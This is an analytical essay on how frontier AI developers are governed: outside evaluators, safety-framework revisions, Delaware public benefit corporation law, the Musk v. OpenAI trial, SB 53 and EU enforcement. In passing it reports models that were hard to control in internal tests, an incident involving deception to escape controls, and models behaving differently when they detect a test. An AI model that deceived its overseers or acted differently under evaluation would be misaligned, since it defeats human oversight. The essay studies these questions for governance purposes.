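OpenAI's first steps to give outside evaluators access fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants and includes rules on scope, secure workspaces, disputes and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had described. Some restrictions are reasonable,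 since evaluators could leak secrets that help other developers. But evaluators who see only what managers agree to show them can do little to make up for a committee not being notified.

Anthropic accepted the evaluators but, by Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, did not agree to a lasting slowdown on its own. The company wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing the whole industry. Amodei thinks even democratic countries can slow down only so far, because they want to stay ahead of China, and that a stronger global agreement is unlikely.

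On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which offers a starting point for shared safety standards. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they still think it is imperative to build smarter AI.

A joint slowdown would help guardians because a committee could delay without falling behind rivals. But waiting for one could become an excuse for not slowing down. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. A company that will slow down only after governments act is therefore likely to continue at full speed through some of the most important decisions.

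### Staff who doubt their own models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

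Staff and outside researchers were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but a guardian who can only block releases would have no power over these models, and the company could still use them to build more capable ones.

The sources were anonymous and nobody has surveyed the staff, so it is hard to say how common these doubts are. But they are consistent with public statements by named employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on testing alignment at Anthropic, said in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives".

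Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson cited delays in training a recent model to allow more security work.

Anthropic gave the more useful answer for a guardian because it accepts that responsibility begins in training. But neither company told Mills who outside management would decide whether an internal model was too dangerous to keep using. If staff with doubts about a model's safety had a protected way to reach the committee or the trustees directly, they could partly make up for the guardians' lack of notice.

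### Revision or erosion

Developers have good reasons to revise rules they wrote for much weaker models. To tell a justified revision from erosion, it helps to know who approved it, when, and on what evidence.

| Change | Known approval | Timing | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Not public | Before any rival had triggered it | Rivals might release unsafe models | Looser |
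| Anthropic drops unilateral pauses, 2026 | The board | Two months before the trust's directors became a majority | Rivals' speed, weak tests, little regulation | Looser |
| OpenAI's second framework, 2026 | Not public | When new laws required one | Legal compliance | Narrower, but enforceable |
| OpenAI's new monitoring and security rules, 2026 | Not public | After the July incident | A documented failure | Stricter |

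OpenAI's new monitoring rules are the easiest to defend because they respond to a failure that the company investigated and publicly described, and because they make its work slower and more expensive. Their fault is that OpenAI introduced them only after the incident.

Anthropic's change is harder to judge. The company published and explained the new policy, and it was not known to be avoiding a particular pause at the time. Its evidence about the tests was real. However, the policy required Anthropic only to consult the trustees about amendments, so the trustees could not block them, and their directors did not yet control the board. The change also followed an earlier revision in the same direction. On balance it looks more like erosion than repair, although the trustees' new right to approve some risk reports offsets part of what Anthropic gave up.

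OpenAI's promised revision of its Preparedness Framework will be a clearer test. The revision would repair the framework if it kept the promise to halt development and still covered internal models, and if the Safety and Security Committee publicly approved it before another model reached a Critical threshold. If OpenAI instead brought the framework closer to the narrower May 2026 document, it would be dropping those protections within months of an incident in which it had needed them.

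## Outside enforcement and proposals for stronger structures

When a developer loosens its safety rules and the body meant to guard its mission allows it, someone outside the company may have to object. Who can do so in court depends on the company's legal form. At a public benefit corporation (PBC), only stockholders can sue over neglect of the mission, and they may profit from that neglect.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

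OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, their directors must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. In *Berkeley Law professor*, Gadinis (2026) describes a July 2026 ruling on this duty, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in which Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of ordinary corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while PBC directors must also weigh other interests.

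The duty is hard to breach because a director satisfies it with any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Suppose a safety team asks for a three-month delay. The board reads the team's report, discusses it for an hour and launches anyway because a rival is about to. A court would probably uphold that decision, and would probably also uphold a delay that cost stockholders $10 billion.

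Owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a director with $50 million in stock can usually vote on the launch. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the three interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, so the company can usually protect that director from paying damages.

Stockholders can sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The threshold in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied only to suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, but it now applies to every suit over the balance.

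At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% of the company was worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic's offering price, about 24,100 shares are enough to sue. A listing makes these suits much easier to bring. A charity concerned about AI safety could afford the shares, but it would still have to win under the lenient standard. Investors who think the directors care too much about the mission can sue under the same rule.

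A company can also stop being a PBC. Until 2020, this required the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock. Delaware now applies its ordinary rule for charter amendments, so the board must propose the change and a majority of the voting stock must approve it. Anthropic's founders could provide that majority, but they could not propose the change without the board. xAI, which had no body charged with protecting its mission, gave up its PBC status and almost no one noticed.

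### Why the public cannot sue

Anthropic's charter names the long-term benefit of humanity as its purpose, but members of the public have no right to enforce it. Under Delaware law, directors do not owe a person a duty merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. A hospital that lost its records in a cyberattack by an AI model could sue the developer for negligence, but not for neglecting its mission. Negligence suits also come after the harm, and the victim has to prove what caused it.

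There are good reasons not to let the public sue to enforce an AI developer's mission. Almost any decision about a powerful model conflicts with someone's idea of what benefits humanity, so one group could sue to stop a release and another to speed it up. Rivals could also sue to slow a developer down.

More people can go to court to enforce a charity's obligations. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the attorney general, a trustee, a donor who created the trust or someone else with a special interest may sue over a charitable trust. In *Holt* (1964), the California Supreme Court let a minority of a charity's trustees sue the majority. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, might therefore be able to sue even if the other nine outvoted them, though nobody has tested this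 at OpenAI.

Because Anthropic was never a charity, attorneys general have no similar role there, and only the company and some of its stockholders can enforce its trust agreement.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The most serious attempt to enforce an AI developer's mission in court came from Elon Musk, an OpenAI donor who had become a competitor. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, and the case later included Microsoft. He claimed he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

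Musk's main claims were breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had used charitable gifts for another purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had profited unfairly from those gifts. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that he wanted up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman.

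Musk first asked the court to block OpenAI's restructuring. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in 2025 because it was "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she ruled that he could take the case to trial. She held that a donor may enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had not lost this right by giving through intermediaries.

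The evidence included notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, when the founders were telling Musk that they wanted to remain a nonprofit. He wrote that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". In 2019 OpenAI moved all of the nonprofit's employees and substantially all of its intellectual property to the new capped-profit company.

Some of the evidence also supported OpenAI. In 2017 Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk did not reply to either. However, the court found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the profit cap or the transfer of assets.

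After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims on 18 May 2026. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the nine jurors answered only the first question on the verdict form, whether he had sued in time. The limit for breach of charitable trust was three years, so his claim had to date from August 2021 or later. Musk argued that the breach was complete, or at least that he learned of it, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury found he had known of OpenAI's plans by 2021. Microsoft won on the same ground. The judge adopted the verdict, which was only advisory.

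The court therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or what a fair remedy would be. OpenAI's lawyer called the decision substantive, arguing that it meant Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor. Even if he had, his motives do not settle whether OpenAI kept its promises.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge thought Musk would struggle, because the question of when the time limit ran out is one of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

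A time limit on lawsuits is a particular problem when a company drifts from its mission in small steps. A donor who sued in 2019 would have faced a nonprofit that still controlled everything and a company that had earned almost nothing, but by the time the change was obvious, it was too late to sue. Murray and Andhov (2026) conclude in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. California's attorney general has ten years to bring similar claims, which suits gradual change better.

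The lawsuit revealed facts that OpenAI had kept private. According to court papers, the original profit cap was "north of $250 billion", an amount investors would have received before the nonprofit shared in the profits. The papers also show that Altman sent Microsoft a restructuring plan in February 2022, 21 months before the board dismissed him in the crisis of 2023. One aim of the plan was to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

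### What public authorities can reach

Musk's case took 21 months from filing to verdict. At the recent rate METR has measured, the length of tasks AI models can do would grow about 60-fold in that time. Public authorities can act faster, but usually only if they have some power before a company makes its decision.

| Enforcer | What it can reach | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI's charitable assets and its 2025 agreements | A year for the restructuring review; possibly days for an emergency court order |
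| California, under SB 53 | False safety statements, missing reports, breaches of a company's own framework | Incident reports within 15 days; penalties only after a lawsuit |
| European Commission | Advanced models on the EU market | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days; an investigation before any fine |
| Investors, under securities law | Misleading statements that cost them money | Usually years |
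| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers | Months to collect evidence, often years to reach an order |

The attorneys general got results at OpenAI largely because the company wanted them not to object and had a deadline from its investors, so delay hurt it more than it hurt the states. A company does not need the states' consent to release a model. To stop a dangerous release, they would have to learn of the danger and persuade a judge before the launch.

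OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general could also weaken. Jesse Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the terms because its structure was making a stock market listing difficult. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects staff who work on these risks when they report serious dangers, and it requires companies to give them an anonymous channel whose reports reach directors at least once a quarter. The channel could help directors who would otherwise hear only from managers.

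California's law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Only the state attorney general can sue to enforce it. A company can legally loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Not For Private Gain notes claims that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but no court has settled them.

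SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report its July 2026 incident. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside tests designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's security evaluations were tests of that kind.

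The European Union has stronger sanctions. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of advanced general-purpose models, and the code of practice of July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. Three percent of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue from January to September 2026 is about $1 billion. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, but this is less useful against a model that the company only uses internally.

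Both laws also give companies a reason to promise less, as OpenAI's narrower framework of May 2026 suggests. Regulators could reduce the problem by setting minimum safeguards themselves, but would have to revise them often as models improve.

Under securities law, buyers in a public offering can sue over a materially false prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them. For example, Anthropic's founders say in their prospectus letter that the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". That statement is specific enough to check. Courts often dismiss lawsuits based on language that is too general to check, such as a promise to benefit humanity.

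But investors would find it hard to sue a company for hiding weaknesses it has disclosed. Gadinis notes that Anthropic warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring misses some of the ways they are used. Any damages would go to investors whose shares fell, even if other people suffered most of the harm.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from both companies about incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could act if a company told customers about safeguards that did not exist. It has no authority to enforce a company's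 mission. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can impose a 20-year order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

### Publishing the agreements and paying for staff

Since outsiders usually arrive late, most proposals for stronger structures try to give guardians more information or powers that start sooner.

The easiest proposal to carry out is to publish every agreement that defines or limits a guardian's power. This guards against repeal and dilution, because stockholders cannot quietly rely on an override that everyone can read. Anthropic has now published its trust agreement, but OpenAI's contract on its safety committee's powers is still private. Not For Private Gain also calls for the release of the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

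Companies can object that such documents contain commercial secrets, but they could black those out. They can also object that the documents show opponents where to attack. That objection has some merit, but determined investors can probably find the weak points anyway, since they can afford good lawyers. A bad rule can still remain in place after it is published.

Oversight bodies also need their own paid staff, mainly to keep managers from bypassing them. A part-time committee cannot read thousands of test records, but a few full-time specialists could follow the important projects and warn the committee before managers made a risky decision. OpenAI's agreements already require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. Thirty specialists at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, less than 0.02% of the roughly $190 billion that the Foundation's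 stake was worth in March.

It would be harder to keep these specialists independent. Most people qualified to check a frontier model could get jobs, with stock, at the company they were checking. Those who hoped to move there later might avoid making enemies. The Foundation could at least hire and pay the specialists itself. Anthropic's trust has no comparable wealth, so the company would have to commit the money years in advance. Otherwise, managers could punish difficult trustees by cutting their budget.

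### Capability triggers and outside evaluators

A guardian's powers could expand automatically when models reach a given capability. This would help keep those powers from becoming outdated, since the guardian would not have to negotiate for new ones when the company least wanted to grant them. For example, a committee that can halt releases might gain control over internal use once AI does half of the company's research.

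Such triggers can go out of date too. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many legal thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models, which developers improved through extra training after the main run. Ball recommends regulating companies instead of individual models, so that the rules also cover internal models and research practices. A trigger could likewise depend on what all of a company's AI can do.

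To remove the company's incentive to report a number just below the threshold, the guardian's new powers could begin on a set date unless an outside evaluator certifies that the company is still below it. Delay or disagreement over the certification would then favour the guardian. Some powers would start too early, but that seems tolerable if they only allow a committee to block decisions.

That makes the evaluators important. Embedding them inside a company, as OpenAI began to do in November 2026, makes oversight harder to bypass because they can see work that never reaches the board. Gadinis gives another reason to want outsiders, noting that in corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the trouble well before anyone else. AI developers also have a newer problem, since Anthropic warns that it may lose sight of its own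 processes as Claude writes most of its code.

Embedded evaluators are weak mainly because they can warn but not stop anything, and because they need the company's permission to stay. Letting them contact the guardian directly would help, because the guardian may have the authority they lack. Requiring the guardian's consent before the company can end their access would also help.

Ball proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Developers would lose this protection if they lost their certification, which would give the certifiers leverage over them.

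The drawback is that some victims would lose the right to sue. Certifiers would also compete for developers' business and might do so by being lenient, so Ball wants the government to supervise them. But the government would then have to detect lax certification of systems it may not understand well, which is part of the problem private certifiers were meant to solve.

### Registers of decisions

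Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record each consequential decision before acting on it. The record would identify who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. The developer would later add the outcome. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary naming the person responsible. Staff who objected would remain anonymous to the public.

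A register would make bypass harder because managers could less easily treat a major decision as routine. It could also expose capture, for instance by showing that a committee had approved 40 releases in a row without changing any. But a register of releases alone would have missed the important decision in OpenAI's July incident, which was the advice on 27 June that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary. Rosenbacke and colleagues would include such decisions in the register, so someone would have had to sign that advice.

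The obvious objection is that people write differently when they expect a lawyer to read what they write. Managers might discuss their real doubts by phone and record only what sounds responsible. They might also refuse useful projects to protect their reputations, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that reviewers judge how someone made a decision instead of how it turned out. That seems right, although a jury may find this difficult to do after a disaster.

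If OpenAI had recorded the 2019 transfer of its assets in a dated public register, donors would have known when to sue, and Musk would have found it harder to claim that he learned of the transfer later.

### Expiry dates for founder control

An expiry date on a founder's control limits how long the founder can keep it after losing interest in the mission. It also protects the mission's guardian from a founder who turns against the guardian and tries to slowly capture it or repeal its powers. The usual dates, seven to fifteen years after listing, are too late to affect decisions made in the next three years.

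Who gets the votes afterwards matters more than the exact date. Under most proposals, power passes to ordinary stockholders. At Anthropic, those stockholders would then choose three of the seven directors, and if the founders were still committed to safety, the trust would lose an ally against investors. A company could instead pass the founders' votes to its guardian. This would keep the votes from investors but leave the guardian with almost no check on its mistakes.

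A compromise would let the founders extend their votes by a few years at a time, with the trustees' approval. The founders would then have a reason to stay on good terms with the trustees, and investors would gain nothing from waiting for the votes to expire. However, the trustees might refuse founders who deserved to stay, because the founders are the people best able to overrule them. It would therefore be sensible for a refusal to also require the consent of some directors the trust had not chosen.
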